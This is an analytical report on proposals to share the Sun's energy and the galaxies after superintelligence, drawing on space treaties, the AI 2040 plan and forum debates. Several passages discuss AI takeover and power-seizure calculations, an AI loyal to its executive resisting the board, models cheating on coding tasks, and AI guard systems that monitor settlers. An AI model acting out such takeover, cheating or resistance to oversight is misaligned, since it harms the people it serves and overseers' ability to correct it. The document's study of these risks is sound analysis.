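Nobody currently has a legal right to such a share. By January 2025, 116 states had joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, according to the UN space committee's (COPUOS) *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). The treaty lets all states explore and use space freely and without discrimination (Article I), but bars them from appropriating any of it by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means (Article II).

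The treaty also describes the use of space as "the province of all mankind", but it doesn't promise anyone a payment or a vote. If anything, it makes equal shares harder to set up. A government that issued titles to sunlight would probably be appropriating part of space, and charging rent for collecting sunlight would be hard to reconcile with free use.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 comes closer to a common endowment. It makes the Moon and the Solar System's other bodies the common heritage of mankind, and commits its members to share the benefits of mining fairly once it becomes feasible. But it has only 17 members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* does not list the United States, Russia or China among them, and India signed without ratifying. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024 after giving a year's notice. The agreement would also divide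 the benefits among countries rather than people, and it doesn't apply beyond the Solar System.

American law favours whoever reaches a resource in space first. *Orbital Enclosure* (Phenomenal World, 2026) describes a 2015 act that allows American citizens and companies to exploit space resources commercially. A company that mines ice on the Moon can own and sell the ice, but not own the ground. The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for space exploration, support this reading of the Outer Space Treaty. They state that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" (quoted in Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*).

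Uzbekistan became the 77th country to sign the Artemis Accords on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The accords are not binding, and they neither amend the 1967 treaty nor create a body to enforce it, according to Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026). They apply only to governments' civil activities, not to companies or armed forces (*Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords*, 2026).

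So a company that collected most of the Sun's light could argue that it had only extracted a resource, not claimed the Sun. Something similar has already happened in orbits around Earth, which no country may own either. Phenomenal World reports that a UN agency grants rights to the best high orbits first come, first served, and that governments and companies have reserved places for satellites they did not really intend to launch. In lower orbits, SpaceX's Starlink now operates about 65% of all active satellites.

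The law may become clearer, but probably not soon. The space lawyer Michelle Hanlon considers the 1967 treaty too vague to settle disputes over lunar territory (The Harvard Crimson, *Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race*, 2026). *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) notes that the UN's space committee has begun a series of six extra meetings. But the United States told the committee's lawyers in 2026 that the world does not need further binding agreements on the fundamental issues (transcript in United Nations, *Outer Space*).

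### Whether ownership would survive superintelligence

Trammell and Patel had assumed that human property rights would last, even over galaxies. Early in 2026 a critic on LessWrong argued that this would be extraordinary. The critic wrote that a property right is an entry in a government database and holds only while someone is strong enough to enforce it, giving the example of the Aztecs, who had plenty of gold until the Spanish, who were stronger, took it.

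An AI with goals of its own would have to choose between keeping the universe and giving it to humans, who might later replace that AI with another. An AI loyal to a company's chief executive would be unlikely to help the board remove him, even if the board had the legal right to do so. Even an AI that respected contracts could persuade its human owners to sign everything away.

The critic also thought that an AI that really cared about humanity would not preserve the distribution of wealth it found. This is a good argument against dividing the stars by wealth, but a weak one against equal shares, because an AI that cared about everyone might well choose something close to an equal division even if no law required it.

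Scott Alexander, who had argued in 2025 that inequality might not become permanent, replied in the comments. He agreed that nobody would own anything if AI had the wrong goals. But he thought developers might build AI that follows its spec, the document in which a company sets out how its models should behave. He expected future specs to resemble today's, with instructions to serve users, obey national law and accept changes only from an authorised board.

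Alexander thought the period between the first AI that works like a good remote employee and superintelligence would leave little time for anyone to replace such a document. Officials would ask obedient superintelligences for advice, and the new order would grow out of the old one, with money still in use. He defended this as one of many possible outcomes, not as a prediction.

The critic and several readers raised doubts about the AI and the people who write its instructions, or specs. Current models sometimes cheat on programming tasks, which one reader took as a sign that they have not really absorbed their specs. Another answered that models cheat because training rewarded cheating on those tasks, and that changing the training prompts makes them cheat much less. The critic pointed out that companies wrote their specs for chatbots, so the specs contain little about what a superintelligence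 should do with its power.

The reader who had brought up cheating compared an ambitious chief executive to Stalin, who gained control by appointing loyal officials. Alexander thought the executive would have a much harder task, because he would have to replace the safety team with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, then spend months retraining every important model without anyone alerting the government. Another reader objected that a whole company might turn against the rest of the world more easily than its chief executive could turn against the company. This is a serious gap in Alexander's argument, because the employees he relies on to expose a plot might share in the gains.

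For Alexander to be right, AI systems would have to keep following instructions after humans could no longer check their work. Those instructions would have to keep referring to human law, and enough of the people able to change the instructions would have to want property to continue. The last condition is fairly plausible, since many of those people would be rich.

The critic is right if even one of these conditions fails. But the critic's premise, that property is an odd thing for a mind to care about, is weaker for an AI trained on human writing and human instructions than for a mind with random goals. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether that training will work on systems much more capable than people, which neither side can show yet.

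Even if Alexander is right, a law-abiding AI could only preserve rights that already exist. It would protect a share in OpenAI but not a claim to a galaxy, because no human has legal title to one. Supporters of equal shares would have to get them into law before AI systems took charge.

### Why the Sun would be easier to share than the galaxies

A company could break an equal division by taking more than its share, and a country could break it by leaving the treaty that created the division. People would notice a huge unlicensed swarm of panels around the Sun, and governments could fine the owner or block its sales on Earth. If someone took a galaxy a billion light years away, the news would take at least a billion years to arrive, so an enforcer would have to travel with the settlers. This is the idea behind later proposals for a nightwatchman AI.

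Equal shares of the Sun's power could also remain large even if divided among many more recipients. If there were a million digital minds and their number doubled every year, there would be about a trillion after 20 years, and each share would still be twenty times humanity's present power use. But after 60 years, each share would be about 350 watts, less than a kettle uses.

A government that stopped passing on the rent could resume the next month. A distant galaxy would be much harder to recover, because its settlers could be out of reach by the time anyone learned what they had done.

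### The case for deciding nothing yet

Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. Within 15 months Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line that divided the Americas between them. They had no maps of the land, and Columbus insisted until his death that it was Asia. Nobody consulted the people who lived there. France and England never accepted the division, but Brazilians still speak Portuguese because of it.

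A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum warns that governments and AI companies could soon divide space in the same way, quickly and with very little knowledge. A summit on AI or a secret deal between a company and a government might fix the terms for a very long time. The post argues that it is much too soon to start dividing up even the Solar System.

Delaying the settlement of other galaxies would lose very few of them. The expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies a year out of reach, or one five-billionth of the total. If humanity waited a century, each person's equal share would shrink by about 4,000 stars out of 250 billion. Ord calculates that a delay of ten million years would lose about 0.2% of the galaxies. He concludes that a delay is worthwhile if it noticeably improves the speed of the ships, the chance of success or the quality of what people do when they arrive.

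But this includes only physical losses. People might lose far more to each other, because those with no work left to withhold will have less power to demand a share later. Companies took the best orbits around Earth while governments were still discussing the rules. Postponing the division therefore works only if nobody can take anything in the meantime, and that requires an agreement now.

Some scientists want an agreement of this kind for the Moon. Pultarova (2026), in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*, reports that they have called for a moratorium on industrial exploitation there because they fear irreversible damage if it moves too fast. Today's governments would give up almost nothing by agreeing to a similar freeze on claims to the stars, since none of them can get there, but the freeze would become harder to maintain once somebody could.

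A freeze also needs a rule for what happens when it ends, or the strongest party at that time will decide. Governments could agree now that everyone's claim is equal unless a very large majority chooses otherwise, and leave open what the stars should be used for and whether digital minds count. The forum post recommends, less specifically, that people draft principles early so that negotiators in a hurry have something to copy. It suggests starting with outcomes that almost everyone would rule out, such as an immortal dictator or minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. The first Geneva Convention began similarly, when a Swiss businessman saw the aftermath of a battle and wrote a book proposing how to help the wounded.

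There is less time to decide about the Sun than about the galaxies. When SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, Musk announced plans for 100,000 satellites and for data centres in orbit. These would use a negligible fraction of the Sun's light, but every company that builds in orbit will have a reason to oppose paying rent for sunlight later.

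## The AI 2040 plan and the sale of space shares, July 2026

Most of the proposals so far would reserve one or two things for humans. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan that combines a guaranteed income, a check on the use of force, basic rights, and a claim to part of space. *AI 2040* is written as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. In the story, AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s and stays there while researchers work on making it safe. Superintelligence follows in 2040.

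The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens.

### A dividend tied to computing power

In the story, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and a citizens' dividend replaces lost wages. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the government ties the dividend to computing power because most other goods become extremely cheap. The dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. But Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a mostly favourable review, gives $45,000 in 2032.

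Alexander's figures imply that the dividend grows 64-fold in two years. According to Bayesian Investor, output in the story grows by slightly more than 80% a year, which would only a little more than triple it over the same period. Most of the dividend's rise therefore probably comes from how the group adjusts for falling prices, or from its growing share of output. The woman with $5,000 a month should not expect $1.6 million a year to buy her 27 times as much of anything that stays scarce, such as land.

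Tying the payment to computing power makes it harder for officials to let the payment quietly fall behind growth, but it also creates a new risk. If the deal between the United States and China broke down, the plan would have governments destroy the newest data centres so that neither side could use them to race ahead. A payment strictly tied to computing power would then collapse during an international crisis.

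People outside the two powers would have a weaker claim. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the new wealth. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much about AI. They would therefore have little to withhold if the two powers stopped sharing.

### Machines that can refuse a coup

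Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs can be trusted, governments give them the final say over nuclear weapons and other decisive force, which Alexander calls the sovereignty layer. Human leaders still make everyday policy. If a president tried to use nuclear missiles to stay in power, the AI in charge of them would refuse.

This would reduce the danger that armed AI obeys a commander who has lost an election, but it would do less to protect voters' influence. The dividend is a matter of policy, so a legislature could still cut it, and an AI that left policy to humans would not interfere. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked whether the US government could decide not to pay, and under the division of powers Alexander describes, it could.

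The handover would also be very hard to reverse, since nobody could force the AIs to give the weapons back. Bayesian Investor notes that the story makes the handover sound promising, though the AI Futures Project seems careful not to say that it would be wise. In a list of open problems in *Plan A*, the group admits that it is especially uncertain about how to organise government and society after advanced AI.

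### Rights and galaxies in the epilogue

An epilogue and a supplement on governing space cover everything beyond Earth. Alexander says the group kept this material out of the main text because it worried that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

Universal rights would apply everywhere, including bans on slavery and torture. The supplement concedes that these rights are hard to define, and raises the question of whether suffering might be acceptable when it is a necessary part of a very good life. Most people would accept a painful operation for that reason, but a cruel owner could try to use the same exception. A right to leave would help, though one defender of the plan noted that the epilogue doesn't specify one.

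Another reader asked why negotiators wouldn't have superintelligent AIs work out the rest of moral philosophy before dividing the universe, if the AIs could define torture. A member of the group replied that people should mostly leave such questions to the AIs by then, and that the epilogue was meant to give a concrete example of a possible solution. Its rules for space are therefore closer to an illustration than to a draft treaty.

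*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, posted on LessWrong the same month, still objected to the rules in detail. According to the post, the epilogue distributes claims on space broadly and lets their owners trade them for assets on Earth. The supplement discusses a waiting period before people can sell, but describes even that as somewhat paternalistic. Rich people end up owning galaxies that were first allotted to many other people. The result is a permanent underclass that is rich by today's standards, which the epilogue presents as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise wonderful future.

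### Whether a rich underclass would matter

The reply's author would be grateful for this future but thinks that people should not accept the underclass in advance. Luxuries matter less the more of them a person has, but energy can also keep someone alive, and extra years of life may not lose value in the same way. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so the owner of one galaxy would have to die roughly a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand.

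This argument is hard to assess because the numbers are so large. If all the hydrogen in one galaxy's stars could be fused and the energy stored without loss, it could power a human body, which needs 100 watts, for roughly 10⁴⁶ years. A thousand galaxies would last roughly 10⁴⁹ years. Many people would not feel poor with one galaxy. The argument is much stronger for someone who sells her whole claim, because her life then depends on what she can buy or collect on Earth.

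The reply also argues that a frozen distribution gives people bad incentives now. If their wealth when AGI arrives fixes their position permanently, they have a reason to take reckless bets and to oppose safety rules that might delay their gains. The supplement similarly warns that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will compete for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

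Letting people sell their shares freely strengthens this incentive. At Kwa's highest estimate of 25,000 dollars per galaxy, someone who made a million dollars before the boom could buy 40 galaxies, or 16 times an equal share. If everyone received an equal share that nobody could sell, the million would buy no galaxies. It would still buy a better position on Earth, so people would still have some incentive to race for money.

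The reply's proposals are meant to make massive redistribution unnecessary, on the assumption that voters will not accept it. One commenter was more hopeful, arguing that people defend inequality today because it rewards work and because they hope to become rich themselves, and that neither reason would apply if AI did all the work.

### A prize for altruism

The epilogue describes a plan to partly correct this by giving 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. According to the reply, the plan is unlikely to work because people who fear permanent poverty would accumulate wealth instead of hoping for a prize, and any test of altruism would be easy to game.

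But the prize could be a strong incentive for ordinary people. A tenth of the reachable galaxies is two billion. If these went to the most altruistic 1% of humanity, each winner would get 25, which is ten times an equal share and far more than most people could afford to buy.

But a prize that large makes faking altruism more tempting. Judges would have to decide whether a man who gave away his savings in the hope of receiving 25 galaxies had been altruistic. The story includes reliable lie detectors for humans, which might catch deliberate frauds, but not people who had convinced themselves that their motives were good. The judges would also have enormous power over the future, so ambitious people would try to become judges or to please them.

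### One galaxy under three rules

The reply's main remedy is to make the claims inalienable and to ban even thousand-year leases. It notes that the law already bars people from selling their organs or, in the United States, most of their pension rights, and it cites Russia's vouchers as a warning.

To compare the rules, suppose the woman with the monthly payment receives a claim to one galaxy. She lives in a country that pays no American-style dividend, so she still has only 5,000 dollars a month. Wealth has grown 80-fold since 2026, which would take about seven and a half years at the growth rate in the story. The most buyers could pay for a galaxy has therefore risen from 25,000 dollars to 2 million, and a buyer offers her the full 2 million.

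If she is free to sell, she accepts, buys a house near her sister and pays for her father's care. She may well be happier than if she had kept a claim to stars she will never see. But if wealth keeps growing by 80% a year, the same galaxy will sell for about $700 million ten years later. She could buy it back only if she had invested the money and earned that return, but she has spent it, so she can leave her children the house but not the galaxy.

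If she has to wait ten years before selling, she rents a flat and her father goes without the care. At the end of the wait, her claim is worth much more and she has a better idea of its value. The law would have to void any promise to sell made before then. Otherwise, a buyer could pay her a million dollars now to sign a contract that takes effect in ten years.

A waiting period also helps only if the shareholder is less desperate when it ends, and many owners of Dawes Act plots were no less desperate when theirs ended. It would work better if growth had made nearly everyone comfortable by then, as the AI Futures Project hopes. It might work worst for people in countries that depend on the two powers' generosity.

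Under a permanent ban, the woman never gets the two million dollars and still depends on her monthly payment. She keeps the galaxy but may have little use for it. According to the reply, nearly everyone would probably find some use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output home. Yet only about a tenth of the reachable galaxies are close enough to send anything back. The others would have value only for owners who wanted to move there or cared what happened there. A ban therefore needs to come with a secure income, because owners could not sell their shares to pay for needs such as a father's care.

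### Whether enough buyers would exist

One commenter doubted that people would sell most of the claims even if they were free to, because if everyone received about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe at once, there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

A shortage of money would limit the total number of sales but would do little to protect the people most likely to sell. If buyers spent a tenth of today's world wealth of $500 trillion, they could offer each person only $6,250 for an equal share, and many people would refuse. But the buyers could concentrate on the poor. About 40% of people own less than $10,000. Buying all of their shares at $6,250 each would cost $20 trillion, or 4% of the world's wealth, and would give the buyers 40% of the galaxies.

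The best argument for allowing sales is that both sides can gain. The woman wants a house, and a group of settlers wants her galaxy. The law could preserve part of that gain by letting owners trade space for other space but not for assets on Earth. She might trade her distant galaxy for a few stars near the Sun, whose energy could at least reach her. Some people would get around this rule by adding secret payments to their trades.

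Another compromise would let people sell all but the last thousandth of their share. kh, who proposed the AGI-free galaxy, wanted everyone to have at least that much. If the stars were divided equally, a thousandth of one share would be about 250 million stars. The gap between rich and poor would still be huge, but no one could sell everything in a bad year. This seems better than a complete ban on sales, because it protects against the worst outcome and still allows most of the trades people want.

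Any restriction would also have to cover leases that amount to sales. At an interest rate of 5%, a 99-year lease on property with a steady rent is worth over 99% of the full price, and a 30-year lease is worth 77%. Lawmakers could limit leases on sunlight to a few years, since a company near Earth could move its panels when a lease ended. But nobody would take a ten-year lease to settle a galaxy that takes millions of years to reach, so the galaxy's owner would have to organise the settlement herself, probably through AI, or leave it empty.

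### Releasing the shares in stages

The supplement also considers releasing 10% of resources now, another 10% in a century, another 10% in a millennium, and so on. If the first round went badly, people could change the rules for the next. Children born between rounds could receive something, and someone who had sold her first claim could get another. A commenter on the plan doubts that people alive today would need to receive the whole universe to support a deal. The delay would waste almost nothing, since few galaxies move out of reach in a thousand years.

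The reply proposes a different schedule, which its author says came from a few minutes' thought. People would divide everything within 1,000 light years now and assign each further shell, 1,000 light years thick, through a later competition or civic process. The rounds would be extremely unequal. The first shell contains roughly ten million stars, about one for every 800 people. Between the edge of the Milky Way and Andromeda, more than 2,000 consecutive shells would contain little except small satellite galaxies. Releasing a fixed percentage each time is more sensible.

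People could also copy themselves to win later rounds, just as digital minds might to win elections. The reply's author suggests treating all copies of a person as one claimant. This would be fair on the day the copies were made, but much harder to defend after they had lived separate lives for a century.

Someone could instead create offspring who were not copies but shared all of their creator's aims. According to the reply, forcing values on them could violate the epilogue's universal rights. But all parents influence their children's values, and an enforcer would struggle to distinguish upbringing from force. A simpler rule would require anyone who created a person to share their own future claims with that person, similar to the split votes proposed for digital minds.

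The biggest weakness of staged release is that somebody has to protect the unreleased 90% for centuries. Another commenter warned that very unequal property tends to become more unequal, because rich people can pay for laws that favour them. If a few buyers collected most of the first round, they might be powerful enough to cancel the second or gain control of all the later ones. Strict limits on sales in the early rounds would therefore make staged release safer.

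### Owners who would use their share badly

An equal division would also give galaxies to people whose plans horrify others. One commenter did not want to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists or secular fanatics. Another replied that the obvious alternative is an all-out war over whose values prevail, and that agreements to live and let live have worked better than most other deals. The second commenter also expected few dogmas to survive unchanged for more than a couple of thousand years.

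AI might change that. A third participant pointed out that a believer could tell an AI to keep them faithful, and others could copy the practice to prove their loyalty. A belief might then last as long as the AI did. The ban on torture would prevent some of the worst abuses, but it wouldn't stop a society from raising every child to be incapable of doubt. One suggestion was a universal rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up.

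A ban on sales might limit the damage, because each fanatic would control only one share. If sales were allowed, fanatics could be among the keenest buyers, since they may care more about a distant galaxy than someone who would rather have a house does. But people with admirable plans for distant galaxies might be just as eager to buy, and a ban would stop them too.

### How secure a cosmic share would be

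The five questions have different answers under the three rules.

| | Free sale | Waiting period | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could break it? | A government that cancels titles, though buyers can legally take over most shares anyway | Lawmakers who shorten the wait, perhaps because owners ask them to | Lawmakers who repeal the ban, perhaps because owners ask them to |
| Would holders notice? | A cancelled title, yes; a bad price, perhaps years later | A change in the law, yes; a disguised early sale, perhaps not | A repeal, yes; a lease that amounts to a sale, perhaps not |
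| Who could respond? | A seller, usually only by proving fraud | An owner, by asking a court to cancel an early contract | An owner or a public trustee, by asking a court to cancel a disguised sale |
| Can it lose value without being broken? | Yes, if owners sell cheaply and spend the money | Yes, if owners are still poor when the wait ends | Yes, if owners can neither use nor reach what they own |
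| Can it be restored? | Only through a buyback or a later round | Easily during the wait; afterwards, as under free sale | Yes, until someone else has settled the galaxy |

The restrictions are easier to undo than they look, because the people they protect may want them repealed. An owner who needs two million dollars today will see a ban on selling as an obstacle, and buyers will pay for her campaign against it. Alaska's Native shareholders can vote to end the ban on selling their shares, but they at least receive dividends while it lasts. The owner of a distant galaxy would receive nothing in the meantime, so a permanent ban on selling galaxies would probably face more pressure from the people it protects.

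None of the rules would stop settlers from taking a galaxy that belonged to someone else. To prevent this, the supplement proposes sending a superintelligent AI with every ship, an idea that Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops further. The July reply sets aside the earlier dispute over whether property rights would survive superintelligence.

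## AI systems as enforcers of human guarantees, 2024 to December 2026

If someone took a person's galaxy, the police could not help, and no human court could compel an AI stronger than every army. Between 2024 and 2026, writers hoped that three kinds of AI would enforce the guarantees that humans could not: AIs that profit from the law, AIs that care slightly about humans, and AIs that engineers build to act as guards.

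### AIs with something to lose

Today the company that makes an AI system owns it and everything it produces. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AGIs own property and make binding contracts, and giving them basic legal protection from threats and harm. They assume that these AGIs will have some goals that humans don't want them to have. Such an AI has little reason to preserve a legal system that treats it as property, but it would have something to lose if the law let it earn and trade.

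Suppose, using invented numbers, that AIs could rob humans of property worth 60, but the conflict would stop all trade for that year and destroy the legal order for good. The AIs give each year 90% of the weight of the year before. If they have no rights, peace brings them only 1 a year, because their owners take the rest. Peace is then worth a total of 10 to them (1/(1 − 0.9)), less than they would gain from robbery. If they have rights and can keep 10 a year, peace is worth 100, more than robbery. Less patient AIs would still rob even with these rights, because at a weight of 80% peace is worth only 50.

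Salib and Goldstein also argue that unfree labour slows growth. They cite Markevich and Zhuravskaya, who found that abolishing serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by 39% to 86%. An AI with goals of its own might likewise work harder if it could keep some of what it earned. But serfs already had families and farms of their own to work for, whereas developers can partly choose, through training, what an AI will work for. The historical evidence is therefore a weak guide to how much AI rights would add to growth.

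AIs with property would also take a share of the economy. If they consumed half of it, humans would be better off only once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. That would take about nine years if those rights raised growth from 20% to 30% a year. But the AIs' share might grow beyond half, since they would probably be the best investors. Salib and Goldstein would address this by taxing large fortunes, whether humans or AIs own them. Someone would then have to make sure the government kept taxing AIs for the benefit of humans, which is a large part of what humans wanted the AIs' help with.

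Other supporters of giving AIs a stake compare humans to pensioners. An American with a six-figure salary gives up roughly a fifth of it to support old people, most of them strangers, because emigrating or becoming an outlaw would be worse. AIs might accept a moderate tax for the same reason. At first, they would lose a lot by leaving the human economy, because humans own the factories, power stations and chips. An AI company that leased these would outgrow one that started from nothing. However, AIs, like human taxpayers, could also legally lobby and sue to have the tax repealed.

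The philosopher Will MacAskill, a researcher at Forethought, recommends in an interview with Wiblin that humans pay AIs, build institutions for making credible contracts with them, and train them to be very averse to risk. Risk aversion could make a small payment enough to deter an AI from seizing power. Suppose an AI values every tenfold increase in its resources equally. It can accept a guaranteed 1,000 units or try to seize power, ending up with a million if it wins and 1 if it loses. Compared with losing, the payment is worth three tenfold increases and winning is worth six, so the AI rebels only if it thinks its chance of winning is more than even. An AI that was indifferent to risk would rebel if it thought its chance was more than about one in a thousand. Either AI would rebel if it were nearly certain of winning.

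### Keeping the law but leaving humans out

The main objection to relying on AIs' self-interest is that AIs could keep applying the law to one another but stop applying it to humans. Critics had earlier raised the same objection to Hanson's argument that AIs would want to preserve the law.

In the example, suppose that of the 10 the AIs gain from peace each year, 9 come from trade with each other and 1 from trade with humans. If they rob the humans and go back to trading among themselves a year later, they get 60 at once and future trade worth 81, for a total of 141, compared with 100 for leaving the humans alone. The AIs would hold back only if they thought it at least slightly more likely than not that the robbery would also bring down their own legal order.

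AIs might be afraid to rob humans if they expected to need the same protection themselves. Guive Assadi, whose case for AI property rights appeared on AXRP, discusses why AIs could have this worry. New models replace old ones, so an AI that helped to rob one obsolete group might expect to be robbed when it became obsolete too. This fear would protect humans much better than trade does. But it would stop working if AIs could upgrade themselves indefinitely, or if they trusted each other to treat retired AIs differently from retired humans.

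The example also suggests that humans are safer with a small share than with a large one. If their property were worth less than 19, the AIs would not gain overall by robbing them, even if the AIs' own law stayed intact. AIs' self-interest could therefore protect a house and a modest pension better than it could protect titles to billions of galaxies.

Trade alone offers humans limited security. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage. But the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that this doesn't stop the stronger side from taking the weaker side's land. Suppose the sunlight on a woman's farm is worth 77 dollars to an AI, and the best she can do with it is grow something the AI values at 5 dollars. The AI gains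 more by taking the farm than by trading with her. Yudkowsky's own examples are horses, which people sent to glue factories after cars arrived, and Native Americans, whose land was worth more to Europeans than trade with them was.

### Sparing humans because it costs little

The 2025 forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that even slight concern for humans would probably be enough for an AI that gains nothing from them to leave them alone. Species now at risk of extinction tend to be those that take a lot of resources to preserve, and farm animals suffer because people profit from using them. A superintelligence would have no use for humans and could keep them comfortable with a tiny part of its resources. Training on human writing might give AIs roughly the attitude that most people would have to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which few would want to wipe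 out if sparing it took few resources and were completely safe. If AIs could also keep their successors' values from drifting, this concern might last indefinitely.

The post's author guesses that humanity has about a 20% chance of extinction and perhaps a 2% chance of getting a significant part of the reachable universe. In most of the remaining cases, humans live well but have no say over anything outside their allotted share. They also lack the matter and energy to grow into minds as powerful as the AIs.

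Yudkowsky had answered the general argument a year earlier. Earth blocks about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's 170 billion dollars is about 77 dollars, yet he will not send a stranger 77 dollars just because he can afford to. He might spend the money on something he wanted. Three billion such requests would exhaust his fortune, and an AI could think of far more than three billion uses for sunlight.

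Yudkowsky is right that an AI that gives human survival no weight would not keep humans alive just because doing so takes few resources. The forum post's author also calls some minimal concern for humans a necessary premise. Yudkowsky notes that an AI that did want to keep humans alive would not need a large Solar System to do it. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. The disagreement is therefore over whether training can give a superintelligence even slight concern for humans. In the same essay, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky says developers cannot do this yet.

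The outcome the post describes, in which an AI keeps people alive without giving them much power, is possible across a wide range of concern for humans. If sparing the Earth takes less than a billionth of an AI's resources, an AI willing to use anything from a billionth to a hundredth of them on humans would produce that outcome. One commenter on the post thought it was very fragile, because a little less concern would mean extinction and a little more would mean sharing power. As with a human reserve on Earth, though, sparing the Earth would take a far larger share of the AI's resources in the first years, so the AI would have to care much more about humans then.

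Another problem is that the AI would decide what counts as sparing humanity. A second commenter pointed out that billionaires do give money away, and that Jeff Bezos paid to raise Apollo rocket engines from the ocean floor for a museum, whether or not the public would have preferred something else. The post's author concedes that a stingy enough superintelligence could let everyone alive today die and re-create humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. That AI would have preserved humanity by its own standards, but the woman who lives on a monthly payment would be dead. To keep a promise to her, an AI would have to care about particular people and what they want, which demands much more of its training than a slight preference for the survival of the species.

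### A guard on every ship

Engineers could instead build an AI solely to enforce certain rules. In August 2026, Forethought worked out a version of this for space, starting from a suggestion in the AI 2040 plan. It calls the enforcer a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", whose only functions are to protect property, enforce contracts and defend the country.

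On Earth, a government can punish a thief after the theft, but news of a conquered galaxy could take millions of years to reach its neighbours. Each neighbour would then have a reason to strengthen its own defences and let others use their resources to fight the war.

Even if galaxies were easy to defend, a single settlement could harm all the others. Its people might waste the energy of whole stars in a race to claim territory. They might create suffering on an astronomical scale, which outsiders could not stop. If physics allows it, they might set off a reaction that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Such settlements could be extremely rare and still be almost certain to appear. If people settled 10¹⁵ star systems and each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of going this badly wrong, about a thousand would.

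Forethought would therefore have every ship leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent nightwatchman. To remain stronger than anyone in the settlement, it would have to watch large factories and any new superintelligence the settlers built. It would block the three kinds of harm above and stop settlers from seizing others' territory. No ship could leave the settlement without a copy of it. People in different galaxies could also ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between them. Forethought is less sure whether nightwatchmen should collect taxes for shared purposes, such as defence against aliens. The settlers would govern themselves in everything else.

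The nightwatchman would be good at protecting a woman's title to a galaxy and could easily enforce a ban on AGI inside one. It would do much less for her as a citizen. It would not interfere if her settlement's government stopped her income or ignored her vote, unless someone had added those guarantees to its rules. It would probably not stop a single prison camp either, because one camp is unlikely to count as astronomical suffering.

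Legitimate authorities could change the rules by sending updates, for instance after everyone voted for a new prohibition or someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe. But an update from Earth would take about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so a warning could arrive after the disaster it was meant to prevent. Most reachable galaxies are too far away to send a message back, so most settlers could never cast a vote that anyone on Earth could count. In practice, the people who wrote the rules before the ships left would decide most of them for everyone else.

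### What could go wrong with a nightwatchman

Forethought itself raises the most serious objections. One is lock-in, the risk that bad rules become permanent. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could end moral progress. If they are too narrow or too easy to change, people will find loopholes or rewrite them for their own benefit. Forethought wants the rules to become final only after careful reflection, and would delay the ships if necessary. A delay would put few galaxies out of reach, but every ship would have to wait, because no nightwatchman could catch one that left early at close to the speed of light.

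Another objection is that identical nightwatchmen could share a flaw. Suppose any design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If all settlements use the same design, there is a 1% chance that every nightwatchman fails. If a hundred independent designs each guard a hundredth of the settlements, there is a 63% chance that at least one design fails, but probably only a small share of the settlements would be affected. The hundred designs are clearly better for protecting property, but a single design is better for preventing a reaction that could destroy the universe, because one failure might be enough to allow it. Settlements could perhaps use separate guards for the two jobs, though each guard would have to be stronger than the settlers and unable to defeat the other guard.

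The nightwatchmen would also need to watch people closely enough to notice a hidden weapon or a plan to disable the nightwatchmen. Forethought would not trust any present government with this power, because a system that can find terrorists can also find dissidents. Forethought suggests that the surveillance could end once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other. Most lives might take place after that point and so be free of surveillance, but nobody would then prevent a galaxy from creating vast suffering.

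Forethought would probably oppose the nightwatchman unless engineers could prove that it would enforce the short list of rules and nothing else. That is a demanding condition. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets a precise specification, but nobody has written one for property rights or astronomical suffering.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* had already proposed a similar guard for the dangerous period around the arrival of superintelligence. Its author, an AI alignment researcher, later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple, who helped start the principles for human dignity, had considered nearly the same idea in 2022. One critic worries that such a guard would come alarmingly close to a world dictatorship, because it would need to limit access to space, monitor AI training and hold a monopoly on force. The critic would rather see people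 develop better technology for defending themselves.

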